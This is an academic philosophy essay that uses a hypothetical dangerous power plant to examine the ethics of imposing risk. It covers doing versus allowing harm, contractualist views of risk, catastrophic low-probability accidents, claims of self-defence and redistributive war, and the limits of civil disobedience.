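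Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but in *The additive fallacy* (1988) he pointed out that Rachels's argument against it works only if each morally relevant factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else is true of the case. Factors may instead combine in other ways, such as by multiplication. A lamp makes no visible difference in bright sunshine, but it still gives light. Similarly, whether someone killed or let die might make no difference when both people are would-be murderers, and a great deal of difference when both mean well. By the same reasoning, defenders of the distinction can't infer that killing is always much worse from one pair of cases in which it seems so. The bathtub cases therefore don't show how a well-meaning operator compares with a well-meaning regulator.

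Kagan's own challenge is to state a version of the distinction that both sorts cases correctly and matters morally. One test counts a person as doing harm if it would not have happened had she never existed, and otherwise as allowing it. This test fails when a new king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. The king clearly only let him die, yet had the king never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat. The test could also misclassify the plant's regulator. If she had never been born, a stricter candidate might have had her job and closed the plant, but this hardly shows that she kills the residents. Asking instead whether the harm would have happened if the person had acted differently erases the distinction, because someone who watches a swimmer drown could also have acted differently.

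Foot and Woollard avoid these difficulties by asking how a person's conduct is connected to the sequence of events that ends in harm, rather than what would have happened without her. They still need to explain why that connection matters. Woollard's answer was that people need protection for what is theirs. Samuel Scheffler's answer is that anyone who holds herself to moral requirements already sees herself as having a special responsibility for what she does, because regulating her own conduct is something she does rather than something she lets happen. If Scheffler is right, even a cost-benefit analyst relies on some distinction between doing and letting happen when she blames an operator for ignoring her advice. His argument does not settle how much weight the distinction should have, or whether it could outweigh a surplus of $2 billion.

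Kamm also gives an example that is difficult for anyone who looks only at totals. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a track where it would kill five others. Almost everyone thinks he must leave the trolley alone, but if only totals mattered, either choice would be acceptable. Suppose similarly that the operator could turn its chimney so that 50 deaths a year happened in the western suburbs instead of the eastern ones. An analyst who gives no weight to the distinction between doing and allowing harm would have no objection, provided that turning the chimney cost nothing.

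### The regulator's share

Suppose the regulator could require the $50 million filter by signing an order, and the operator could fit it without being told to. If neither acts, 90 people whom either could have saved die each year, at a net loss of $850 million. On the outcome-weighing view, both have failed equally. The regulator could not excuse herself by saying that the emissions came from the operator's chimney, any more than Jones could excuse himself by saying that the boy had slipped.

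Jonathan Bennett, another critic of the distinction, explains why people might still judge her more gently. It is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone, and we rightly blame people more for harms they could easily have avoided. When the two are equally easy, he sees no moral difference. Signing an order takes very little effort, so the general rule does not reduce this regulator's blame. An inspectorate with 20 staff and 1,000 plants is in a different position, because the hours it spends on this plant might save more lives at another.

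The residents could also prevent the deaths by buying the filter themselves for $5 each, or a charity or a neighbouring government could buy it. Rachels extended his argument from medicine to famine in a companion article, *Killing and Starving to Death*, and the outcome-weighing view does demand a lot of anyone who could save lives cheaply. A defender of the view can say that the law should give the job to whoever does it best, which will often be the operator. But this assigns the job for convenience, while many residents would say that the operator must pay because the emissions are its own.

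On this view, the regulator would also be responsible for the results of being too strict. If no filter existed, closing the plant would save 100 people a year but lose $3 billion in benefits. If the plant's electricity kept 500 people alive, closing it would cause a net loss of 400 lives, and she would be as responsible for those deaths as if she had killed the people herself. The hospital in Foot's example would have a duty to release fumes that kill one patient if doing so saved five others, although Foot argues that it must not.

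### Justifying the plant to each resident

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, other people's gains cannot simply outweigh one person's objection. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. According to Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), a reasonable objection must rest on how a principle affects a single person, so people cannot pool their complaints. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

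Suppose killing Bob would spare 10 million people a slight discomfort that each would pay $2 to avoid. Those payments total $20 million, twice the value of a life in the plant's accounts, so an analyst who went by the total would have to favor killing him. A contractualist compares Bob's death with one person's discomfort and finds Bob's objection far stronger. Contractualists consider the reasons that people in a given position generally have, rather than each person's preferences, so a resident who merely hated the look of chimneys could not veto the plant.

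To apply this test to the plant, contractualists have to decide how to treat people who might or might not be harmed. Those who take the ex ante view judge a principle by the prospects it gives each person before anyone knows the outcome. Johann Frick defends this view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger, who opposes it, describes it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) as favouring the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on what the policy can be expected to bring that person. If the plant's benefits are spread evenly, each resident gains $300 a year and bears a risk priced at $100. On this view, nobody can reasonably object, because everyone has an expected net gain of $200.

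On the ex post view, which Scanlon himself first defended, we judge a principle by what people will end up suffering under it. The operator knows that about 100 residents will die next year, though nobody can name them. Sophia Reibetanz argued that when we know a principle will leave someone badly harmed, we should credit that person with a complaint based on the full harm, even if we cannot yet identify her. Each of the 100 loses the rest of her life, whereas closing the plant would cost nobody more than $300 a year. So any of them could reject a principle that lets the plant run, and the plant must close.

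Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that neither route gives contractualists what they want. She says that many of their principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if they covered ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk. The plant supports her first objection. Ten million residents' net gains of $200 each add up to the analyst's $2 billion, and when everyone has the same prospects, asking each person separately cannot change the answer. Her second objection is aimed at views like the ex post one, since airlines and building sites also kill a few people in most years.

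Endörfer thinks that the ex post view is less restrictive than this suggests, because compensation can remove a victim's complaint. If 100 people lost an arm each year because of the emissions, and $500,000 fully made up for each injury, the residents could compensate all of them by paying $5 each. Nobody would then have a complaint strong enough to close the plant. Nothing can make up for death, but if the emissions killed 100 people and the electricity kept 500 alive, the 500 would have equally serious complaints against closing the plant. Some contractualists would let the greater number break the tie. They can defend ambulances that run red lights in the same way, as long as the ambulances save more people than they hit.

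Endörfer accepts that a practice should usually stop if it kills some people and only brings convenience to others. He says that perhaps airlines should not fly over people's homes unless they can compensate anyone injured by falling debris. This conclusion is hard to accept, but he considers the alternative callous.

He illustrates the callousness with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being hit. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hit, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person, so someone neutral about risk would prefer the advance payment if the airlines raised it to $1. A contractualist who looks only at prospects would then have to tell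 Jeb that he had already received his dollar. Jeb and his neighbours might be risk-averse and prefer insurance, but Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger advance payment would still persuade them.

The ex ante view also makes the plant's permissibility depend on what people happen to know. Suppose a blood test could show which 100 residents would die next year. If residents took the test, those 100 would have terrible prospects, and each could reject the plant. If nobody took it, everyone would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and the plant could run. An operator could therefore keep its justification by making sure nobody found out. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts this dependence on information about who will be harmed among the view's main faults. He proposes that contractualists compare what people actually suffer, but count the risks they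 had to live with among their burdens.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount each person's complaint according to their objective risk of harm, not our ignorance about who will be harmed. If genes already determine which 100 residents will die, their complaints have full strength whether or not anyone has tested them. If chance will decide who falls ill, each resident has only a small complaint. This view removes the operator's reason to avoid the test. It also makes the plant's permissibility depend on whether genes or chance determine who falls ill, which has no obvious moral importance, since 100 people die either way.

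### Who gets the $3 billion

So far each resident has received an equal share of the benefits. Suppose instead that the electricity goes to another country and the whole $3 billion goes to 30,000 shareholders there, who receive $100,000 each. The cost-benefit analysis still shows a surplus of $2 billion, but the residents now bear all the danger and gain nothing.

Even a view on which the plant must be justified to each resident can permit it. On the ex ante view, each resident's complaint is about a risk priced at $100, while each shareholder would lose $100,000 if the plant closed. If only the largest individual burden counts, the shareholders' claim prevails. The residents could instead ask for compensation of $100 each, but this would cost $1 billion, or about $33,000 per shareholder, so each shareholder would again have the larger burden. If the same shares were spread among 30 million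 people, each would pay only about $33, and it would be much harder for any of them to refuse. The strength of the residents' claim would then depend on how many people own the plant, which is odd.

Contractualists can avoid this problem, because people can reject a principle for reasons other than its effects on their welfare. Endörfer reports Rahul Kumar's view that conduct may be objectionable in itself, for example because it is unfair or stigmatising. Both kinds of contractualist can use this view to condemn someone who fires a revolver at strangers' legs and pays for the injuries. The residents could say that using their city in this way is unfair, whatever the size of the individual losses. They would then need to explain when an exchange of risks and benefits is fair.

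Hansson begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when other considerations may override it. It is not enough that the total benefits exceed the risk, since they may go to people other than those exposed. But requiring each activity to benefit every person it exposes by more than the risk would stop nearly all traffic, because you gain nothing when a stranger drives through your town. A rule that lets everyone drive can still leave both of you better off, because you may drive too.

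People also exchange risks of different kinds. A factory near your home may make something you never use, while its customers live near another factory that makes something you do use. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risk-taking and asks whether it works to each person's advantage. That condition alone would allow a society in which one class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So his final proposal is that people may expose someone to a risk only within an equitable system of sharing risks and benefits that also works to her advantage.

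A plant that gives each resident $300 for a risk valued at $100 could meet this condition. If all the profits go abroad, the plant fails the condition unless residents get something comparable in return, such as goods from dangerous factories in the shareholders' country. A token payment would not be enough, because residents are entitled to a fair share of the advantages. The operator must also justify exposing each particular resident, not just show that the risk is acceptable in the abstract.

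Hansson calls his proposal preliminary, and it leaves many questions open, including who decides whether a system is equitable. It also does not resolve the ex post complaint. The system cannot have turned out to the advantage of a woman whom the emissions kill at 30. If the condition is to permit any deadly activity, "advantage" has to mean good prospects, and her family could then raise the same objection as Jeb.

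### A small chance that everyone dies

If only the residents' deaths count, someone who maximises expected value must treat versions A and B alike, because version B's 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10 million lives also has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this rules out a common kind of caution. If every death counts equally, nobody may prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do, because the first means 0.001 expected deaths and the second only 0.0005.

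She can still count losses beyond the individual deaths. An accident in version B would also destroy the city's schools, archives and businesses, and leave nobody to rebuild them. At $10 million each, the residents' lives come to $100 trillion, and the plant breaks even if the total loss is $300 trillion. So she would reject version B if she thought the end of the city was more than three times as bad as the deaths of its residents counted one by one.

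Hansson questions whether she should maximise expected value in such a case. The usual argument for doing so is that it works in the long run. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Version A is like this, but in version B the expected 100 deaths a year never occur. A world with 1,000 such plants, each near a different city, would lose a city about once a century, so there would be some long-run average to consider. If each of the 1,000 plants endangered the whole planet, there would be a chance of about 1% each year of an accident that killed everyone, after which there could be no others. Hansson says that events on that scale cannot average out, even if every human decision maximised expected value.

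Errors in the estimate are also much more dangerous in version B. If the true probability were 3 in 100,000, the plant's surplus would vanish, and nobody would notice because there are no death records to check the figure against. Hansson adds that for people who are not experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk. If there is a 1% chance that the safety study is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from the possible mistake.

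On the ex ante view, the two versions are again alike if a resident cares only about her own chance of dying. Most people care about more than that. If she dies in version A, she can expect her children and her city to outlive her, but in version B she cannot. If she would want more than $300 a year to accept version B, she has a personal reason to reject it, which contractualists can recognise without adding up anybody's losses. Placani and Broadhead note that lay people consider catastrophic potential when judging risks, and that many authors think such factors are relevant. The surveys in which people minded one large accident less than many small ones suggest the opposite preference, though none of them involved the loss of everyone a respondent knew.

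Version B may be easier to permit than version A on the ex post view. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and allows that complaints about less likely harms may be discounted. Someone is practically certain to die in version A, but the chance is only 1 in 100,000 in version B. A contractualist could therefore close the plant that kills 100 people a year and allow the one that might kill 10 million. Zameska describes the ex post view differently, as counting an outcome at full value however improbable. That would rule out version B, but it would also bring back the problem of paralysis.

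Ex post contractualists can do better by remembering that they are judging general principles, not single plants. A principle that permitted version B would also permit similar plants. With 1,000 such plants near different cities, at least one city would almost certainly be lost within 500 years, so its residents would have a foreseeable complaint. If every plant threatened the whole planet, the chance of losing everyone within a century would be about 63%.

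Version B is also arguably fairer in one respect. In version A, the survivors enjoy cheap electricity each year while 100 of their neighbours die for it, whereas in version B the residents all live or all die, so none of them benefits from another's death. This argument holds only if the people in danger are also the people who benefit. Villagers across the border who would die in the same accident but get no electricity could make the same complaint that the residents made when the profits went abroad. If the accident could kill everyone on Earth, Hansson's condition would require the operator to show that a farmer on another continent also gets a fair share of the advantages.

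## The view that exposed people may defend themselves against those who endanger them

Some philosophers hold that if an operator wrongfully puts a city in serious danger and refuses to stop, the residents may stop it themselves, using force if nothing milder would protect them. The usual examples of self-defence involve an attacker with a knife or a gun. The residents in version B have no attacker, and an accident will probably never happen, so anyone who extends the right of self-defence to them must explain what they would be defending themselves against.

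### Locke on acting in time

John Locke dealt with part of this problem in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he defended a people's right to replace a government that betrays its trust. In section 220 he argued that if people may act only once their oppression is complete, relief comes too late, and they are in effect told to become slaves first and look after their liberty afterwards. He concluded that people faced with tyranny have "not only a right to get out of it, but to prevent it".

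His reasoning applies even more strongly to version B than to tyranny, because nations have sometimes escaped from tyrants, but nobody would survive an accident that killed the whole city.

Locke also described the evidence that justifies acting early. He imagined passengers whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, where they would expect to be enslaved, and returns to that course whenever storms or leaks force him off it. The passengers need not wait to see the harbour before concluding where he is taking them. However, they are inferring a plan from the captain's conduct, and the plant's operator has no plan to destroy the city. Locke's argument supports early action against an intended harm, but it does not establish how probable an unintended disaster must be before people may act.

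He also ruled out force where the law can provide a remedy. A traveller may kill a robber who demands his purse at sword point, even if it holds less than twelve pence. But the traveller may not even hurt a man who agrees to look after £100 for him and then refuses to give it back. The second man takes far more, but a court can recover the money, whereas it could not restore the traveller's life if the robber killed him. The residents' loss would be as irreparable as death at the robber's hands, but like the owner of the £100, they may have time, even years, to go to court.

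Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, revive a Protestant tradition of lawful resistance that is older than Locke. They apply it to algorithms that governments use to allocate benefits or assess criminal risk. In their view, a credible threat of interference, even without actual harm, entitles a person to refuse to submit to a system that imposes moral assumptions on her. This threshold is easier to accept for refusal than for force. Someone who used force in response to a threat would need a stronger justification, since other people would suffer if she were wrong.

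### Anders on the nuclear threat

The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in the 1980s that nuclear technology had already put everyone in a position of self-defence. *State of Emergency and Self-Defense* (Anders, 1986) presents his case as an interview with an imaginary and increasingly alarmed questioner. Anders regarded the right to defend oneself against a threat of death as part of natural law. He thought everyone had this right because nuclear missiles and power stations threaten everyone alive and everyone who might live later. In his view, the people responsible created a state of emergency merely by accepting the possibility that others would be destroyed, even if they did not want a war or an explosion. In that state of emergency, people could defend themselves without any state's approval.

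Anders then argued that peaceful protest was useless. He said that a hunger strike harms only the person who goes hungry, and that a policeman in full riot gear cannot hold the flowers that demonstrators offer him. He compared such protests to the "happenings" that artists staged in the 1960s, which only pretended to be real actions. When his questioner objected, he asked whether it would have been immoral to kill Hitler. He considered the leaders who controlled nuclear weapons in his own day more dangerous than Hitler had been.

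Anders allowed violence only as a last resort and in response to other people's violence or threats. It had to end when the emergency ended, because its only purpose was a world without violence. He said he was sorry to reach this conclusion, but he also declared that people who prepare or accept the annihilation of millions have no right to go on existing. This goes well beyond self-defence, which permits only as much harm as is needed to stop the threat. Anders's statement would cover even a minister who has left office and no longer threatens anyone.

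Anders defended similar views in a conversation with the journalist Manfred Bissinger in December 1986. The conversation provoked many replies, and the book *Gewalt* (1987), whose full title includes the question "Violence: Yes or No?", printed it together with responses from prominent public figures. The paper *Entre légitime défense et état d'urgence* uses the term "passive legal violence" for the kind of threat he meant. The term also fits the plant, because its operator has a licence and attacks nobody.

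Dries objects in *Technischer Totalitarismus* (2013) that Anders's call for violence contradicts his own theory of technology. Anders believed that people had created a technological world they could no longer understand or control, and that technology now ruled them. If he was right, attacking what he called the "power elite" would leave the real source of the danger in place.

Anders's argument may also justify too much violence. Airlines and dam owners, too, accept that people might die. If that were enough to justify violence, almost anyone could be a legitimate target, and the problem of paralysis would return in a more dangerous form. Anders could reply that only nuclear technology threatens everyone, but this is much more plausible for a nuclear war than for an accident at a power station. He also needed to say how likely a catastrophe must be to justify violence. The comparison with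 Hitler doesn't help here, because Hitler intended to kill and did so on a vast scale.

### Whether the global poor could fight a just war

Philosophers have examined the right of self-defence more carefully in a debate about global poverty, where the deaths are not in doubt. Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the world's poor as well as failing to help them. Rich countries treat whoever seizes power in a poor country as entitled to sell its oil, which encourages coups and helps dictators pay for weapons. Banks lend to the same dictators, and the country must repay the loans after they have gone. Patent rules keep new medicines out of poor people's reach, and rich countries protect their farmers with subsidies that poor countries cannot match. Pogge (2013), in *Poverty and Violence*, put deaths from poverty-related causes at 18 million a year, about a third of all deaths.

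Lippert-Rasmussen (2013), in *Global Injustice and Redistributive Wars*, asked what poor countries could do about this if Pogge were right. A redistributive war is one that poor countries fight to change the global economic order. He had set out four premises in a discussion of an earlier draft, which the University of Oxford recorded in 2010:

1. If rich countries killed 18 million people in poor countries each year by military means, they would be liable to a defensive war.
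2. If Pogge is right, rich countries kill 18 million people a year by imposing an unjust global order.
3. Pogge is right.
4. There is no morally relevant difference between killing people by military means and killing them by imposing such an order.

It follows that rich countries are liable to a redistributive war. Lippert-Rasmussen believes the first premise but does not defend it to pacifists. He assumes the third only to see what follows from it, so he mostly argues for the fourth.

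Bombs kill directly and trade rules do not, but Lippert-Rasmussen argues that this difference does not matter in itself. He compares a bomb whose blast kills people with one that starts a long, complicated chain of events ending in the same number of deaths. It would be absurd to think better of someone for using the second. He accepts that long chains usually make the outcome less certain, and that attacking whoever started the chain is then less likely to be necessary. But if Pogge is right, the global order kills people very reliably. Nobody can say in advance who will die, but the same is true of poison gas and nuclear weapons.

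Another difference is that rich countries do not intend these deaths. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a nation that can avoid violent strife at home only by firing missiles at another country. Firing them prevents the strife whether or not they hit anything, and the nation does not want to hurt anyone. He thinks the other country may still defend itself, since it need not let thousands of its citizens die merely because their deaths are a side effect.

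Often someone else, such as a dictator, also stands between rich countries and the victims. Lippert-Rasmussen compares this with a woman who tells a ruthless gunman that she will buy the produce of a family's farm if he seizes it. The family may resist the gunman. If resisting him would be futile, but attacking the customer would remove his reason for seizing the farm, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks they have a just cause for attacking her too. A participant at the University of Oxford discussion objected that contributing to a harm is not enough for liability. If a murderer uses a heavy book as a club, its publisher has contributed to the death but is not a legitimate target. But a government that buys oil from a dictator is more like the customer, who knows what kind of man she is encouraging, than the publisher, who had no idea what would happen.

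Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that poor countries should go to war. If rich countries are liable, a war would not wrong them, but it could still be impermissible because it would fail or cause too many deaths. Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes liability from permissibility because rich countries would be responsible for much of that destruction. If their power to retaliate removed their liability, an aggressor could gain immunity by building a doomsday bomb that would go off whenever anyone resisted. He returned to the argument in *Pogge, poverty, and war* (2017), again assuming that Pogge's claims are correct.

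### If the rich only fail to help

The second premise holds only if rich countries do harm rather than merely allow it. Lippert-Rasmussen illustrates allowing harm by imagining that people long dead built a complicated computer through which all international dealings must pass. Only rich countries can change its software, and they leave it alone because it benefits them. As a result, poor people cannot afford treatment for diseases that would have existed anyway. The rich countries would be acting wrongly, like someone who lets a stranger drown to keep his clothes dry. But they would be allowing harm, and a war against them might be harder to justify than one against countries that killed the same number of people with weapons.

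Pogge could answer that governments continually renegotiate the real global order, so its effects are their own doing. But some people would die of poverty even under just rules, so we can count the victims of the present rules only by comparing those rules with some alternative. Pogge holds that there is no natural starting point for this comparison, because countries that deal with one another need some set of rules. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts this and suggests that the right comparison might be a world in which rich countries had stopped dealing with poor ones. If more people would die in that world, it would be difficult to say that rich countries are killing poor people now.

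Pogge finds it credible that the distinction affects how much violence is justified. If another state starves your country by blockading its ports, you may respond more violently than if it lets the same famine happen by refusing to send food. Other philosophers think that refusing help can also justify war. In 1980 David Luban imagined two countries separated by a mountain range that stops the rain from reaching one of them. Drought threatens millions there with starvation, and the other country has plenty of food but will not share it. Luban thought the starving country could fight for the food, although he later qualified his views considerably. Cécile Fabre, in *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), defends wars against those who cause severe deprivation and against those who wrongly fail to relieve it.

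Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue more cautiously that if contributing to poverty gives the rich stringent duties towards the poor, the rich who fail in these duties are liable to defensive force. They state this principle only for people who contribute to poverty, not for those who merely fail to help.

Burri and Christie, in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, object to this restriction. Suppose a mudslide threatens two villagers and you are the only person who can warn them. You need not risk your life to do so, but you must warn them if it only means missing a film. If you culpably refuse, Burri and Christie think others may in principle harm you much more than that, even kill you, if nothing less would save the villagers. Duties to help should be modest because heavy ones would leave us little freedom to run our own lives, but someone who can avoid the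 greater harm by missing a film keeps that freedom.

They admit that their view may at first seem implausibly harsh, and that nobody else appears to have defended it explicitly. If they are right, a regulator who culpably refuses to sign an order for the plant's filter could be as liable as the operator. Most philosophers who accept the distinction would say that her initial duty was limited, and that her refusal does not turn it into a duty to give up her life.

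### Objections to a redistributive war

Lippert-Rasmussen has doubts about Pogge's account of the causes of poverty. At the University of Oxford discussion he pointed out that many of the world's poor lived in China and India, where nobody could blame their poverty on dictators who overthrew democracies to sell natural resources. He thought his argument would hold even if the true figure were 9 million deaths a year. Another participant said that the world economy had developed over generations without anyone designing it, and that its effects looked much more like letting people die than killing them. Lippert-Rasmussen replied that companies sue manufacturers of cheap medicines, and so prevent poor people from being saved.

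A more common worry is that most people in rich countries contribute very little. Pogge counts about 990 million people in the European Union, North America and Japan. Dividing 18 million deaths a year equally among them gives one death per person every 55 years, which is far from negligible. But an equal division is misleading, because a president has much more influence than a shop assistant. If the shop assistant had voted differently, probably nobody would have been saved. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that wars against military aggression raise the same problem, so if she would be liable when her country killed people with bombs, she is also liable when it kills them through trade rules.

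Pogge accepts the comparison and rejects liability in both cases. He thinks that everyone keeps the right to life, including murderers and people who support unjust wars. Killing someone in self-defence may be permissible because the need for defence outweighs her right to life, but she still has that right. Lippert-Rasmussen's conclusion would imply that hundreds of millions of people, including children and people who campaign against their governments, had forfeited part of their right to life because of what those governments did. Pogge compares this idea with the bombing of Dresden, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which treated whole populations as if they had forfeited their right to life.

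Lippert-Rasmussen can say that ordinary defensive wars also kill children, and that a redistributive war need not target civilians. This shows that the two kinds of war face the same restrictions. But a war with "a very large number of civilian casualties", as he put it, could still wrong those civilians, because even if complicit adults were liable, their children would not be.

Pogge also thinks that a redistributive war would fail. When he wrote, India accounted for less than 3% of the world's military spending and African countries for less than 2%, while the United States and its allies accounted for over 70%. He adds that war would not be a last resort. Dictators who profit from the present order would not risk their power to end poverty, so such a war would require new leaders across Africa and India who cared about the poor. Those leaders would not need a war, because they could do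 a great deal through reforms at home and joint negotiations abroad.

A respondent at the University of Oxford discussion wondered whether we can demand good prospects of success from people who are starving and have tried everything else. Lippert-Rasmussen mentioned the Jews of the Warsaw Ghetto, who could fight with dignity even if they knew they would die. Another participant thought hopeless resistance might be excusable without being justified. Burri and Christie agree with Pogge that violence against rich people would be futile or backfire, and say that harming people to no purpose wrongs them. They find non-violent ways of taking money from culpable rich people more plausible, though they doubt these would end poverty without reforms that rich countries supported.

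### A disaster that has not happened

Several of these objections don't apply to the plant. Its operator chose to build it, a fairly small number of people run it, and we can compare the city with what it would be like if the plant closed. In version A, the residents could use most of Lippert-Rasmussen's argument unchanged. The operator would find it harder than rich countries do to claim that it only allows the deaths, and it doesn't matter that nobody can name the victims or that the operator regrets what happens to them.

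The argument is much weaker in version B. Lippert-Rasmussen could dismiss the length of the causal chain because deaths from poverty are so predictable, and he accepts that the likelihood of harm might affect what people may do in self-defence. If residents injured anyone while forcing the plant to close for a year, they would have done certain harm for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster. The missile example gives the residents some support, since the missiles might all miss, but Lippert-Rasmussen describes a country that expects thousands of deaths. He does not say what the country could do if each launch had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting anything.

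Lippert-Rasmussen briefly discusses risk, drawing on the philosopher Jeff McMahan. McMahan considers a country partly responsible for the increased risk if its unjust aggression makes others more likely to commit similar wrongs. This might help to justify using force against that country, if force would reduce the risk. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that poor countries could make the same complaint about rich ones that make coups more likely. But McMahan's aggressor has already done something wrong, so the added risk strengthens a case that victims already have, whereas in version B the risk would have to justify force on its own.

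Locke's argument shows why the residents cannot wait for certainty, but acting on a prediction is also dangerous. Pogge thinks we should judge rules about violence by what real people would do with them, including people who are incompetent, self-righteous or dishonest. A rule that permitted force to prevent future disasters would be especially easy to abuse. Anyone could predict a catastrophe, and if force stopped the activity and no catastrophe followed, supporters of the force could say they had prevented one.

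## The view that resistance must answer to the law, and how courts have judged protesters

Many political philosophers conclude that people exposed to a risk must work through public procedures, such as elections, licensing hearings and lawsuits. They argue that if anyone who foresees a disaster may use force to prevent it, those with the most alarming forecasts will tend to act, whether or not they are right. On this view, people may sometimes break the law in protest, but must do so openly and leave the final decision to the public. Judges and juries face similar questions when protesters who blocked a power station or a company's doors plead that they were preventing something worse.

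### Whose estimate counts

Suppose the operator in version B puts the yearly chance of the fatal accident at 1 in 100,000, while some residents put it at 1 in 100. Both may have studied the evidence honestly. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls listed reasons why sincere and reasonable people disagree: evidence can be complex and conflicting, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgement depends partly on the lives they have led. If these residents may stop the plant by force because they trust their own figure, then by the same rule neighbours who think a blackout would kill hospital patients may use force to keep it running, and neither group could object to the other's use of that rule.

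Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who need a common policy but disagree about what it should be have good reason to accept a majority vote, since it gives everyone's opinion equal weight. A resident who loses a city vote over a plant and then shuts it by force gives her own opinion more weight than those of millions of other people, even if she thinks the city is making a terrible mistake.

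Even well-meaning people will act too often if each decides alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that sabotaging the plant would do more harm than good, and that each of 100 groups studying the question has a 1% chance of concluding otherwise. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one group will attack the plant, even though nearly all of them will judge correctly.

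This argument also applies to operators. If 100 companies consider building a dangerous plant, the one that goes ahead is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. A licensed operator can reply that a public authority checked its figures. An operator that never needed a licence imposes its own estimate on everyone else, much as a saboteur would. Anyone who tells residents to respect public procedures should therefore also want a public decision before the plant opens.

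A vote is also easier to accept when the losers can hope to reverse it. Opponents of a bad tax can campaign for its repeal, but an accident in version B would leave nobody alive to campaign. This gives the residents a stronger reason to demand that the city reconsider before an accident happens, and perhaps to break the law in making that demand, but it does not entitle them to seize the plant.

### Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience

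Rawls defended some lawbreaking of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He had in mind a nearly just democracy, whose citizens normally have a duty to obey even some unjust laws. A minority there may use civil disobedience to tell the majority that it is violating principles of justice which it accepts itself. Rawls set three conditions:

- The injustice is substantial and clear.
- The protesters have appealed to the majority by legal means, in good faith, and failed. Rawls waived this condition in extreme cases.
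- Minorities with equally good grounds for disobedience coordinate, so that together they do not undermine respect for the law.

Residents would struggle most to show a clear injustice. Rawls reserved civil disobedience mainly for violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, and for blatant denials of equal opportunity. He thought it much less suitable for disputes about whether economic policy is fair to the poorest, because these depend on theories and statistics that reasonable people read differently. A dispute over a probability of 1 in 100,000 seems to have the same problem. In version A, the residents could answer that the integrity of the person is a basic liberty and that about 100 people die every year, but in version B that answer depends on the disputed probability. The residents would have a clearer case if the operator had hidden a safety study or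 the city had refused them a hearing, because people could recognise either injustice without agreeing about the reactor.

Besides accepting punishment, protesters on Rawls's account must leave the majority free to refuse, because they are appealing to it. Peter Singer similarly argued in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) that people could break the law to win a hearing or to ask the majority to reconsider, but that coercing the majority was much harder to reconcile with democracy. On his view, a sit-in at the plant's gates is easier to defend than a long fuel blockade.

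### Delmas's defence of uncivil disobedience

Candice Delmas considers these limits too strict, even for citizens of democracies. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she starts from the reasons philosophers have given for obeying the law: a duty to support just institutions, fairness to others who do their part, a duty to rescue people in danger, and the obligations of membership in a political community. She argues that under serious injustice the same reasons can require people to disobey, and that their disobedience may be uncivil, a term she uses to include covert, evasive, offensive and violent acts. People who sheltered fugitive slaves in the United States, for example, had to keep their plans secret, and it would be strange to think less of them for avoiding prison. Delmas still requires resisters to respect other people's interests, including their lives and bodily safety.

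In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Kimberley Brownlee keeps the term "civil disobedience" but drops some of Rawls's requirements. She does not require protesters to give advance notice, because the police might then prevent the protest. She also does not require them to be willing to accept punishment. In *Why Not Uncivil Disobedience?*, William Scheuerman replied to the defenders of incivility that they underrate the value of openness and respect for law among equals who disagree.

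Delmas's argument from rescue applies most easily when the danger is plain. If a resident can see that a valve is about to burst, she may surely cut a fence to close it, just as she may trespass to pull a child from a pond. But most of the plant's opponents would be acting on a disputed prediction, whereas anyone could see the suffering of the slaves whom others helped to escape. Secrecy also prevents others from catching a mistake. The objection is much weaker against an engineer who secretly copies a safety study that the operator has suppressed, because she gives the public better evidence for its own decision.

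### People without a vote

Waldron's reason for accepting a majority decision does not apply to the villagers across the border, because the decision gave their opinions no weight. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if democracy means giving a say to everyone a decision might affect, nearly everybody in the world should have one. Since that is impractical, he suggested limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. A city that accepts no such limits and pays no compensation cannot expect the villagers to defer to its vote as its own citizens should. The villagers might still have peaceful options, such as asking their government to negotiate or to bring an international claim.

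Future people cannot protest, so others have to act for them. But nobody elected those others, and their opponents can claim to represent the same people. A campaigner may want to close a plant for the sake of children born in 2070, while an engineer wants to keep it open so that those children inherit a richer country. The fact that future people cannot vote is therefore a good reason to hear campaigners, but not to let them decide.

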